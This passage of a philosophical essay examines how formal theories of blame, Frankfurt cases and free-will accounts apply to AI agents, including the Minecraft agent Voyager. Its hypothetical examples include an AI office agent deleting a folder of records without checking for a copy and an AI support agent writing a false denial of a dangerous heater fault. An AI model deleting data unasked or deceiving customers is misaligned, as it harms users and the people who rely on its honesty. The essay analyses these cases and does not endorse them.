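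The score also depends only on the situation before the agent acts. If a second copy of the records turned up the next morning, the agent's score would still be 0.54. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility and don't say how to combine them with this score.

### Whose probabilities and whose costs

The agent's own beliefs are not always the right basis for measuring blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several bottles of beer, thinks an accident unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions, and whose patient then dies. Both would get a low blame score if it were based on their own estimates. For the doctor, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he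 should have had, those of someone who had read the warning.

The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose the office agent put the chance of loss from deleting at 0.1 because it assumed a copy existed and never checked. By its own estimate, asking would not have helped, and leaving the folder alone would have reduced the risk by 0.05. Its score would then be 0.03 instead of 0.54. If it could have checked for a copy with one command, 0.54 seems much fairer.

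Costs raise the same problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure them by the agent's utilities and include costs such as effort, danger and emotional upheaval. Suppose training has made the agent so averse to interrupting people that asking has a cost of 9 instead of 1. Asking now yields only 0.06, so the agent's score drops to 0.51, the figure for leaving the folder alone. We would hardly blame a clerk less because he hated asking questions. We could use a reasonable agent's costs instead, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people will disagree about a reasonable person's probabilities and utilities.

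### Removing options

With these numbers, removing the function for asking lowers the office agent's blameworthiness only from 0.54 to 0.51, because the agent could still have left the folder alone. Removing only the option of leaving the folder alone would keep the score at 0.54. Removing both lowers it to 0, because no alternative is left to compare with the deletion.

The score is the largest of a set of numbers, one for each alternative to the action. So if we hold the probabilities, the costs and N fixed, removing alternatives never makes the agent more blameworthy, and makes it less blameworthy only if the best alternative is removed and no remaining one ties with it.

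This claim is about a given action, but a restriction may change which action the agent takes. Suppose the agent would have asked if it could. Asking instead of leaving the folder alone scores 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.18. Once the developer removes the function, the same agent deletes the folder and scores 0.51. The restriction has made the agent more blameworthy by leading it to do something worse. It seems better to blame the developer for that difference, but a score for the agent alone can't show this.

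The other kinds of restriction fit the same scheme. A penalty for asking lowers the cost factor, which can reduce the agent's score to no less than the 0.51 it gets from the option of leaving the folder alone. If the agent knows or should know about a mail filter that discards its questions, the filter has the same effect as removing the option to ask. If it couldn't have known, its score stays at 0.54, because the score depends on what it was reasonable to believe. A trained disposition doesn't lower the score unless we count the agent's aversion as a cost.

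In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) built a system that learns probabilities and utilities from data and computes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score. For one experiment, they asked people what they would do about a runaway trolley. The options were to do nothing, flip a switch (which works with probability 0.6), push someone in front of the trolley (which works with probability 0.8), or jump in front of it and save everyone else.

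With five people on the main track, flipping the switch gets a blame score of 0 for their deaths when compared only with doing nothing, and 0.307 when compared with all the options. Pushing would have improved the odds by only about 0.2, so the 0.307 must come from the option of jumping. This is odd, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced the cost factor partly to avoid blaming people for refusing to give up their lives. If Hammond and Belle had not included jumping as an option, the score would have been at most 0.2.

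They also set N in this experiment at 1.1 times a figure computed from the costs of the listed actions, so the option set affects the score in a second way. If we similarly set N at 1.1 times the largest extra cost in the office case, removing the option of leaving the folder alone reduces N from 4.4 to 1.1. The agent's score then falls from 0.46 to 0.05, even though asking is the best alternative with or without that option.

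### Two assassins who are certain

Two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Suppose each assassin was certain that the other would shoot and would not miss. Each then believed that the victim would die with probability 1 whether or not he himself fired. Holding fire would not have lowered that probability, so both score 0 for blame. If each had instead put the other's chance of killing the victim at 0.95, each would score only 0.05.

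Using a reasonable person's probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the assassins' beliefs were reasonable. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, make this point with 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die. Each fisherman's prediction was correct, and each has a blame score close to 0.

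Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to blame the group first. They compare what happened with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the blame to account for the cost of coordination. They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. If the two assassins could have agreed at no cost to hold their fire, the pair's blame is 1. In either order, the first assassin adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets 1/2.

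That is better than 0 but only half of what a lone assassin would get, and with three certain assassins each would get 1/3. Friedenberg and Halpern require the shares to add up to the group's blame, so their method makes the assumption that Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. It also makes blame depend on whether the assassins could have reached an agreement. Friedenberg and Halpern think fishermen who cannot communicate should get very little blame. This is more plausible for people earning a living than for people who have each decided to kill.

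Under this method, weaker options can increase a member's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill because five members vote no. One of the five believed that n members applying social pressure could raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Given her beliefs, the committee's degree of blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. Another of the five thought the pressure would add only 3n points. Given her beliefs, the committee's blame is lower, at 0.317, but her own is higher, at 0.079, possibly because what she could have done with her own vote matters more when the group can do less together.

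### Counting the chance of being a cause

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible when both assassins are certain. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome, by a refined version of the necessary-element test, and if the agent believed that some alternative would have done one of the following:

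- made the outcome less likely
- left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent's own action would cause it

The certain assassins are responsible because of the second clause. Beckers had already calculated the probabilities for a version of it in a 2019 talk, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*. Each assassin's chance of causing the death is 1 if he shoots and 0 if he doesn't. Neither could have saved the victim, but each could have avoided causing the death. Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score, the definition requires the action to have actually caused the outcome. If the victim collapses from a faster assassin's bullet and the slower assassin's bullet misses, the slower assassin isn't responsible for the death, although he still deserves blame for trying.

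Why not look only at the chance of being a cause? Beckers answers with a bomb that has two switches. Turning on either switch sets it off, but through different detonators:

- Detonator 1 works only if switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off.
- Detonator 2 works only if switch 2 is on and switch 1 is off.
- Detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on.

An assassin in charge of switch 2 thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. His action will cause the explosion only if switch 1 is off, so he has a 0.4 chance of being a cause. If he had left switch 2 off and his colleague had turned on switch 1, detonator 1 would have worked partly because switch 2 was off. Leaving it off would therefore have had a 0.6 chance of being a cause. Turning on switch 2 made the explosion certain but reduced his chance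 of causing it. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome takes priority, and that the chance of being a cause matters only when an agent can reduce it without making the outcome more likely.

Beckers then turns the definition into a degree of responsibility. He picks out the alternative that makes the outcome least likely and, if there is a tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. The degree is:

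(drop in the probability of the outcome) + α × (drop in the probability of causing it)

Both drops are relative to that alternative. A negative drop in the probability of causing the outcome counts as 0, and the whole degree of responsibility is 0 if the agent isn't responsible. The weight α sets how much the second part matters. Beckers leaves out costs because he thinks they belong to blame, which he treats as a further question.

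He illustrates this with a reliable assassin and a hesitant one who almost never shoots. This time both shoot, and the victim dies. He gives no numbers, so suppose the hesitant assassin expects the reliable one to shoot with probability 0.9, the reliable one expects the hesitant one to shoot with probability 0.1, and nobody misses. Let α be 0.5.

| Assassin | Drop in probability of death | Drop in probability of causing it | Degree |
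|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Hesitant | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Certain that the other will shoot | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

Under the formula, the reliable assassin is more responsible because he had more reason to think that the victim's life depended on him. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people judged in the same way. Participants assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when either action was enough for the outcome, and to the agent who acted atypically when both were necessary. The formula fits the second result too, because if it took both bullets to kill the victim, the hesitant assassin would expect his shot to matter more.

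The reliable assassin's score of 1.4 shows that the sum can exceed 1. We could divide by 1 + α to return it to a scale from 0 to 1, but a bigger problem is that Beckers doesn't say how large α should be. The reliable assassin is nine times as responsible as the hesitant one when α is 0, a little over twice as responsible when α is 0.5, and less than twice as responsible when α is 1. The formula ranks these two assassins in the same order whatever α is, but the ratio between their scores means very little.

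Removing an option affects Beckers's degree differently from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score. Beckers's degree compares the agent's action with the safest alternative, however burdensome. In the office case, the degree therefore changes if the agent loses the option of leaving the folder alone, but not if it loses the function for asking.

Removing an option can even raise the degree of responsibility. Suppose a disk has a 0.6 probability of failing overnight and destroying the records on it. The agent could leave the disk alone, or it could try a repair that would prevent the failure but has a 0.5 probability of destroying the records itself. Instead, the agent deletes the records. The repair is the safest alternative, so with α at 0.5 the degree is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. If the developer had blocked the repair, deletion would be compared with leaving the disk alone, which has a higher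 risk of loss but no risk that the agent causes it. The degree would then be 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.9. It is hard to see why an agent should be more responsible for deleting records because it could not attempt a risky repair.

### Avoidance potential

Beckers took the idea of counting the chance of being a cause from *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2012). Braham and van Hees introduced the "avoidance potential" of an action, which measures how far the action would keep the agent from being a cause of the outcome. A 2009 draft of the paper counts the combinations of other people's likely choices in which the agent would not be a cause. Their later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, uses the probability of not being a cause. On their account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action was a cause and some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

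The two-sniper example comes from their work. The first sniper's preferences guarantee that he will shoot. If the second also shoots, he is a cause of the death, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0, while holding his fire has an avoidance potential of 1. The second sniper is therefore responsible if he shoots, even though he could not have saved the victim.

Only other people's preferences limit which alternatives count as feasible in this calculation. Braham and van Hees say that a sniper should not be excused just because his own preferences also made him certain to shoot. If we apply this to an AI agent, one with a trained disposition to delete files still has the alternative of keeping them.

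Braham and van Hees exclude alternatives that are too burdensome to be reasonable. In their example, a driver hands over his car to an armed carjacker, who uses it in a bank robbery in which innocent people are hurt. Refusing would have kept the driver from contributing to the robbery, but it would have risked his life, so it wasn't a reasonable alternative and he isn't responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead reduce his blame according to that risk, but not to zero. Braham and van Hees don't say what makes an alternative reasonable, but assume that some moral theory will settle it. Criminal law similarly relies on the idea of a "reasonable opportunity to avoid" an act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*.

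They also don't assign amounts of responsibility, although they think avoidance potential would be a natural basis for doing so. The table compares the three approaches in the office case, assuming that any loss would be the agent's doing, that both alternatives are reasonable, and that α is 0.5.

| Alternatives to deleting | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers's degree of responsibility | Responsible by avoidance potential? |
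|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, leave alone | 0.54 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Ask | 0.54 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Leave alone | 0.51 | 1.28 | Yes |
| None | 0 | 0 | No |

If failed uploads were so harmful that nobody could fairly expect the agent to leave the folder alone, the third answer in the last column would change to "no". The developer would then have relieved the agent of all responsibility by removing the function for asking, but under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure the agent would still bear some blame.

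### What the theories assume

All three theories assume that the agent controls what it does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the debate about free will and assume that agents always have choices. Braham and van Hees assume that agents are autonomous, in a sense weak enough that someone who gives in to a threat still chooses autonomously. Beckers counts any action as under an AI system's control if it results from the system's program running correctly. A working thermostat would meet this condition but fail the condition on belief, since it has no beliefs about what would happen if it left the heating off. An AI agent's responsibility would then depend on whether it has such beliefs and whether its listed alternatives were really open to it.

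The theories also depend on a correct list of the agent's options. Even Hammond and Belle's system, which learns its probabilities from data, has to start with a fixed set of actions. An AI agent that can type any command into a computer has an enormous number of options, and they almost always include an easy command that would have prevented the harm. If we count every possible command, nearly every harmful action gets a high blame score. We could instead count only the tools that the developer described to the agent, but then the agent's blame would depend partly on that description.

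Braham and van Hees acknowledge that choosing a model is partly a moral decision. A committee member who votes against a bad decision may seem blameless if the model covers only the vote. If the model also covers how the committee was formed, she may be responsible, because the vote might never have happened if she had refused to join.

Braham and van Hees also describe two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. They conclude that neither friend is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely. The other two theories give the same result. But the model starts on the day of the meeting. If it started the evening before, when either friend could have telephoned, both would be responsible.

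## Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black: blame without an alternative

All three theories of blame and responsibility in the assassins' case imply that an agent that can only delete the folder is not responsible for the loss. This reflects the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate usually took the principle for granted until Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it is false.

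### Three threats and a watcher

Frankfurt starts with threats. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Frankfurt thinks that Jones's responsibility depends on what moved him:

- A stubborn Jones never changes his mind, whatever the cost. The threat has no effect on him, and he is fully responsible.
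- A terrified Jones forgets his earlier decision and acts purely out of fear. He isn't responsible for the action, though he may be responsible for having made the decision.
- A level-headed Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision and not because of the threat. Frankfurt holds him as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

The level-headed Jones seems responsible despite having no alternative. But a defender of the principle can reply that he did have one, since he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to interfere unless he must. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make Jones decide to do it and carry it out. Readers can choose the method, such as a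 threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain, so long as they agree that it would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

Black is a more powerful backup mechanism than the script in the office case, because he makes even Jones's decision inevitable, while the script left the agent free not to delete the folder.

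According to Frankfurt, we excuse people who say they couldn't help it because we assume they are telling us why they acted. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there, so Black's presence is no excuse. The principle Frankfurt proposes instead is that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. "Only" matters because someone with no alternative may also really want to do what they are doing.

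Jones's blame score can still be well above zero, because the scores for blame depend on what the agent reasonably believed. He knew nothing about Black, so from his point of view he could have refused. If he had known about Black, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score would fall to zero even if the knowledge had not influenced his decision, and Frankfurt's argument counts against that result.

### Does Jones really lack an alternative?

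One reply is that Jones does have a small alternative. In John Martin Fischer's version of the case, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican if he shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat. Jones votes Republican without the device intervening. He could not have avoided voting Republican, but he could have avoided doing so *on his own*. Philosophers call such an alternative a "flicker of freedom". Braham and van Hees's avoidance potential rests on a similar idea, since it includes alternatives that would not have prevented the outcome.

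Fischer answers that this flicker is too weak to explain why Jones is responsible. If the device had switched on, Black would have controlled Jones, so the difference would have been in what happened to Jones rather than in what he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of the principle respond that an alternative doesn't have to be an action, and that it may be enough if it shows Jones wasn't bound to decide as he did.

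This dispute remains open, but saving the principle in this way makes it much less useful for excusing agents. Suppose a designer blocks every option but one, using devices that act only when the agent starts to choose something else. The agent would still have a flicker of freedom, so it would have no excuse under the principle.

Another reply is that Frankfurt assumes what he needs to prove. Black has to know what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests that Black might rely on a sign, such as a twitch in Jones's face. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier had already settled what Jones would decide. Many defenders of the principle deny that anyone is responsible for such a decision, and Frankfurt can't simply assume that they are wrong. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after Black saw it, so he had a real alternative.

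Frankfurt's supporters have tried to build cases that avoid this dilemma. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and nothing determines whether one will. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats. No earlier event guaranteed his decision, but he could not have decided otherwise, because the moral reason he needed would have set off the device.

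Alfred Mele and David Robb remove the sign. In their case, a process in Jones's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Critics object that a brain in which every other path is closed differs little from one in which the decision is already determined.

In 2020 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found little consensus on the principle. The dilemma is mainly a problem for people who think determinism rules out responsibility. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have no reason to excuse Jones just because something earlier settled his decision.

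Some compatibilists nonetheless reject Frankfurt's argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but holds that stories like Frankfurt's should not change anyone's mind about the principle. A compatibilist could say that responsibility requires only a general ability to do otherwise. Someone stranded in the wilderness without a car still has the general ability to drive. Likewise, Jones still has the ability to vote for the Democrat, because Black never interfered with it. But a person in a locked room also has the general ability to walk out, so if general ability is all that matters, the principle can't explain why the lock excuses them for missing an appointment.

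A positive argument also supports the principle. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So she is blameworthy only if she could have refrained. Anyone who blames Jones must reject one of these steps, and each is plausible. The argument doesn't show that praise requires an alternative, because someone who does the right thing has done what they ought to do.

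### How much stronger a desire would have had to be

Even if Frankfurt is wrong and responsibility requires an alternative, the ability to do otherwise might come in degrees. The legal philosopher Michael Moore describes what those degrees could be. He thinks people who do what they most want to do are fully responsible, and that the question of an excuse arises only when they fail to do what they most want.

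Suppose Alan is on a diet. He wants to keep to it more than he wants cake, but he eats a slice. On Moore's view, Alan could have *chosen* otherwise if he would have done so had he wanted to badly enough. He could have *acted* otherwise if he would have done so had he formed a firm enough intention. Moore sets how firm the intention must be at the minimum that morality demands of a person like Alan, so that a small child or someone drugged against their will can be excused when their resolutions do not last.

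Both conditions come in degrees. If a slightly stronger desire to keep to the diet would have stopped Alan, he was well able to resist the cake and is highly responsible for eating it. If only an overwhelming desire would have stopped him, he was much less able and is less responsible. Moore accepts that the point at which "won't" becomes "can't" is somewhat arbitrary. He thinks the law has to draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale.

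Moore sometimes describes the degree of ability instead as how close the actual world is to a possible world in which the person acts otherwise. Kaiserman shows that this is a different measure. Suppose Becky has poisoned the cake and very nearly confesses to Alan. He would have refused the cake if she had confessed, so the actual world is very close to one in which he refuses it. But her nearly confessing does not increase his self-control.

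### Alan and the neuroscientist

Kaiserman's main objection (2023) adapts Frankfurt's case. Suppose Alan is highly responsible for eating the cake, because a slightly stronger desire to refuse it would have stopped him. Now suppose a neuroscientist is watching his brain. If she detects a strong desire to refuse the cake, she will stimulate his neurons so that he chooses to eat it anyway. She detects no such desire and does nothing. With her there, no desire to refuse would have been strong enough to stop him, so on Moore's measure Alan had no ability to choose otherwise. Yet she didn't influence him, and he seems just as responsible as before.

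The objection also works in reverse. Suppose a severe compulsion makes Alan eat the cake, so he bears little responsibility. This time the neuroscientist is ready to cure him as soon as she detects a strong desire to refuse. Again she detects none and does nothing. With her there, a much weaker desire would have been enough for him to refuse, so Alan is more responsible by Moore's measure. But she never cured him, and he acted under the same compulsion as he would have without her.

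Moore suggests a possible repair, based on the philosopher David Lewis's work on dispositions. We still ask what would have happened if Alan had strongly wanted to refuse, but we also suppose that his brain kept the relevant intrinsic properties, the ones that don't depend on anything outside him. The hostile neuroscientist could force him to eat only by changing some of those properties. If we hold them fixed, Alan's desire leads him to refuse, so he counts as able to do so. In the other case, we hold the compulsion fixed, and he counts as unable to refuse.

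Kaiserman replies that a backup mechanism can be one of the agent's intrinsic properties. Suppose Alan has a dormant compulsive disorder that only a strong desire to refuse cake would trigger. He has no such desire and eats the cake for ordinary reasons. The disorder is part of his brain, so holding his intrinsic properties fixed doesn't remove it. He could not have chosen otherwise even on the repaired measure, but the disorder had no more influence on him than the neuroscientist did.

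| Case | Apparent responsibility | Moore's measure of ability | Repaired measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alan, hostile neuroscientist | High | None | High |
| Compulsive Alan, kind neuroscientist | Low | Raised by her presence | Low |
| Ordinary Alan, dormant disorder | High | None | None |

Kaiserman thinks any similar repair will fail, because the same method produces a counterexample to each. We ask the defender of a measure for two cases, one in which a person is not responsible because they lacked the relevant ability and one in which a person is fully responsible. We then change the first case so that a process like the one in the second produces the action first, and whatever removed the ability never has to act. The person still lacks the ability but now seems fully responsible. A defender could avoid the counterexample by making "could have done otherwise" depend on what actually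 caused the action, but that would largely concede Kaiserman's point.

### Letting the actual causes set the degree

Kaiserman proposes instead that an agent is responsible for an action to the degree that reasons for the action, and the absence of reasons against it, contributed to causing it. Suppose Alan and Betty both eat cake because they want some. Alan would have stopped if he had learned that the cake was poisoned, but Betty has a disorder that would have made her eat it anyway. Following Sartorio, Kaiserman says that the absence of poison is one of the causes of Alan's eating but not of Betty's. Reasons and their absence therefore contributed more to his action than to hers, so he is more responsible.

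Kaiserman's account differs from Moore's even when there is no backup mechanism. Suppose a child resists one marshmallow now in order to get two later, which is what the child most wants. Moore would give the child full credit. Kaiserman would give only partial credit if the child would have given in without some lucky circumstance, such as the marshmallow's colour. Similarly, he thinks that some people with addictions take a drug entirely for reasons, such as relief from withdrawal, and are fully responsible, while others are less responsible because a craving partly causes them to take the drug without giving them any reason to.

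This account has the same problems as the river case, because it needs degrees of causal contribution and a way to separate causes from background conditions. It may also rely on alternatives more than it seems to. Suppose the hostile neuroscientist is watching Alan. If he had learned that the cake was poisoned, he would have wanted to refuse it, she would have stepped in, and he would have eaten it. The absence of poison therefore made no difference by the simplest test of causation. To count it as a cause, we can assume the neuroscientist does nothing, just as we kept Billy's rock in his hand. Kaiserman can accept this, since Sartorio allows that facts about causes may rest on facts about what could have happened. But on this reading, his account still depends on what Alan would have done in other circumstances if the neuroscientist had not intervened.

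### Reasons and difficulty

Fischer and Ravizza also look to the process that actually led to the action, and they require it to respond to reasons. The process must be *receptive*, meaning that it recognizes reasons in an intelligible pattern. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees no problem with $2,000 has not understood the reason. The process must also be *reactive*, meaning that it would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity, because people often see what they should do and don't do it.

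Coates and Swenson treat both requirements as matters of degree. In one of their examples, Marcia, a depressed friend, deserves less blame than Thomas mainly because she is less reactive. In another, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop, and each would have refrained if they had noticed a security camera. They are about equally reactive, but Alexandra is less receptive because she understands moral reasons less well, so Coates and Swenson consider her less responsible.

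They deal with Frankfurt's case by ignoring anything causally isolated from the action. Two murderers whose actions have identical chains of causes are equally blameworthy, even if a neuroscientist stood ready to force one of them to kill. The same rule seems to cover Alan's dormant disorder, which was in his brain but had no effect on what he did. Responsiveness to reasons and Kaiserman's account therefore agree about restrictions that never take effect.

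Coates and Swenson also consider an agent's history. A racist who has blinded himself to certain reasons through years of choosing to think hateful thoughts gets little or no reduction in blame, because he is responsible for the blindness. An AI agent's insensitivity to a reason usually comes from training it did not choose, so the agent would seldom be denied a reduction on this ground.

In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that blame depends on how difficult it was to do the right thing, as well as on responsiveness. Difficulty can mean the effort an action takes or the sacrifice it requires. Coates and Swenson's scale of reactivity can miss such difficulty. Suppose two employees would report a dangerous machine in exactly the same circumstances, but one has a severe stammer that makes every phone call exhausting. If neither calls,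 the one with the stammer seems less blameworthy, although they respond to reasons in the same way.

But difficulty doesn't always reduce blame. A cruel man may find it very hard to be kind because he enjoys cruelty so much, and that is no excuse. Hartford argues in *Difficulty & quality of will* that difficulty reduces blame only to the extent that it weakens the evidence that the agent cared too little. The employee with the stammer may care a great deal about safety and still not call, while the cruel man's difficulty is that he doesn't care. This also explains why a clerk's hatred of asking questions is hardly an excuse. When a trained AI agent has a strong aversion to asking, it is often unclear whether the aversion stops it from acting on its concern for the user or is itself a lack of concern.

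### A filter that never fires and a tool never given

A restriction excuses an agent only if it helps explain what the agent did. Suppose a heater company's AI support agent knows that one heater model is dangerous. An output filter checks each message before it goes out and would replace any admission of the fault with a denial. A customer asks about the heater, the agent writes a denial of its own accord, and the filter lets it through. The customer could never have received an honest answer, but this doesn't excuse the agent, because the filter did not influence what it wrote. The agent also had more freedom than Jones, because it could at least have written an honest message.

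The answer changes if the filter influenced the agent without firing. The agent might have known about it and written the denial because an honest message would not have got through. Or the developer might have used the filter during training and penalized every message it blocked, so the agent learned to write denials. In both cases, the filter helps explain the denial and could reduce blame.

On Kaiserman's view, training might not affect an AI agent's responsibility, because he thinks that people who act entirely for reasons are fully responsible however they came to have those reasons. But *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone can accept Frankfurt's point about Black and still believe that determinism rules out responsibility, because Black only stands by, whereas in a deterministic world the past actually produces the decision. Training also produces the agent's behaviour,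 so people who take this view of determinism have a similar reason to doubt that a trained agent is responsible.

A missing tool differs from an idle filter because an absence can be a cause. Suppose the office agent had no function for asking employees. If it would have asked before deleting the folder, the lack of the function helps explain the deletion. If it would have deleted the folder anyway, the lack of the function doesn't explain the deletion and should not reduce the agent's blame. Even in the first case, Frankfurt's principle doesn't excuse the agent, because it could have left the folder alone and so did not delete it *only* because it had no alternative.

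The missing tool may still reduce blame in another way. Kaiserman compares someone who takes a drug to avoid the harm of withdrawal with someone who takes it just to feel good. Even if both act wrongly, he thinks the first is less blameworthy because their action is less wrong, though both are equally responsible. Similarly, deleting the folder is easier to justify if the agent's only other choice was to let the morning's uploads fail than if it could have asked. The agent might then deserve less blame but be just as responsible for what it did.

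If the agent denies the fault equally often in repeated runs with and without the filter, the filter probably doesn't explain the denial. But this test can mislead, as the case of the terrified Jones shows. He had already decided to act and would have done the same thing without the threat, yet he acted only out of fear.

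## The Minecraft agent Voyager: whether an AI agent has alternatives at all

A restriction can take away an agent's alternatives only if the agent already had some. Someone who thinks a language model merely computes its next word may deny that it ever had any. This denial matters even if Frankfurt is right that blame doesn't require an alternative, because people who make it usually also conclude that the model doesn't act for reasons.

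### How Voyager plays

Minecraft is a video game with no fixed goal or story, in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an agent that plays it without human help. Its decisions come from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and it works in a loop:

- **Choosing a task.** GPT-4 receives a description of Voyager's possessions, health, surroundings, and past successes and failures. It proposes a next task that serves the goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible".
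- **Carrying it out.** GPT-4 writes a short program for the task and runs it in the game. If the game replies that Voyager needs seven more iron ingots, GPT-4 revises the program. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded, and after four failed rounds Voyager moves on to another task.
- **Remembering.** Voyager stores programs that worked in a library and reuses them in later ones.

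Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, over three times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. Agents have become much more capable since 2023, but Voyager's simple design makes it easy to see where it might be making a choice.

### Three conditions for free will

The philosopher Frank Martela argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that Voyager has "functional free will". An entity has it if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Martela reaches the same conclusion about Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He doesn't claim that either is conscious, or that its intentions alter chains of physical causes.

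The theory behind this comes largely from Christian List, whose *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) gives three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. We can apply each to Voyager.

*Intentional agency* means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Voyager once tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After an error message, it crafted a wooden axe instead. The natural explanation is that it wanted an axe and wrongly believed that the game had acacia ones.

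*Alternative possibilities* are different courses of action that the agent could take. In a desert, Voyager could collect cactus or go looking for iron.

An agent has *causal control* when its intentions make the difference to what it does. To pass List's test, the agent must be such that it would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted again with the same intention in similar circumstances. Voyager seems to pass, at least roughly, because GPT-4 writes a different program when the task is different.

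To connect how we explain Voyager with what it is, List builds on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett sometimes says that any system we can usefully predict this way is by definition an agent. List treats the usefulness of the explanation only as evidence that the system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in electromagnetism because they need it to explain what they observe.

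This evidence counts only if treating the system as an agent explains its behavior clearly better than other accounts do. For a thermostat, a mechanical explanation is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, and is just as good. List says the same of a simple chess computer, which we can describe as a rule that assigns one move to each position.

List adds that it may be practically infeasible to explain a very complex AI system without treating it as an agent. This seems to make his test depend on our ignorance, so that Voyager would lose its free will if researchers learned to trace every computation in GPT-4. List has a reasonable answer, because he asks which explanation is better and not just which ones exist. A complete record of someone's neural activity would still be a poor explanation of why they voted "yes", since many other patterns of activity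 would have produced the same vote. But a better low-level theory of language models might make talk of their beliefs unnecessary, as it is for the thermostat.

### Several options in deterministic code

A deterministic program has only one possible next step from any exact state. List replies that "possible" means something different when we describe the program as an agent.

Suppose three exact states of Voyager's program, m1, m2 and m3, all fit the description "has a wooden pickaxe, is healthy and wants to discover new things". They differ only in details such as the order in which the prompt lists Voyager's possessions. The code leads from m1 and m2 to mining coal, and from m3 to hunting a pig. Only mining coal is possible if we know that the program is in m1, but both actions are possible if we know only the description. List holds that what is possible given the description is what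 matters for free will, because explanations of choices use this sense of possibility. For example, a political scientist explaining a vote assumes that the voter could have chosen any of several parties, and that the voter compared them before picking one.

The logic is sound, but it may not give us what we want from an alternative. In this example, the order of a list decides between the coal and the pig, and that order isn't a reason for choosing either. List's own example raises the opposite problem. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink, yet he says that he could order otherwise. If every exact state that fits his preferences leads to the same drink, even the coarser description allows only one outcome. Wine is then an option only in the sense that we have to include it among the things he compared.

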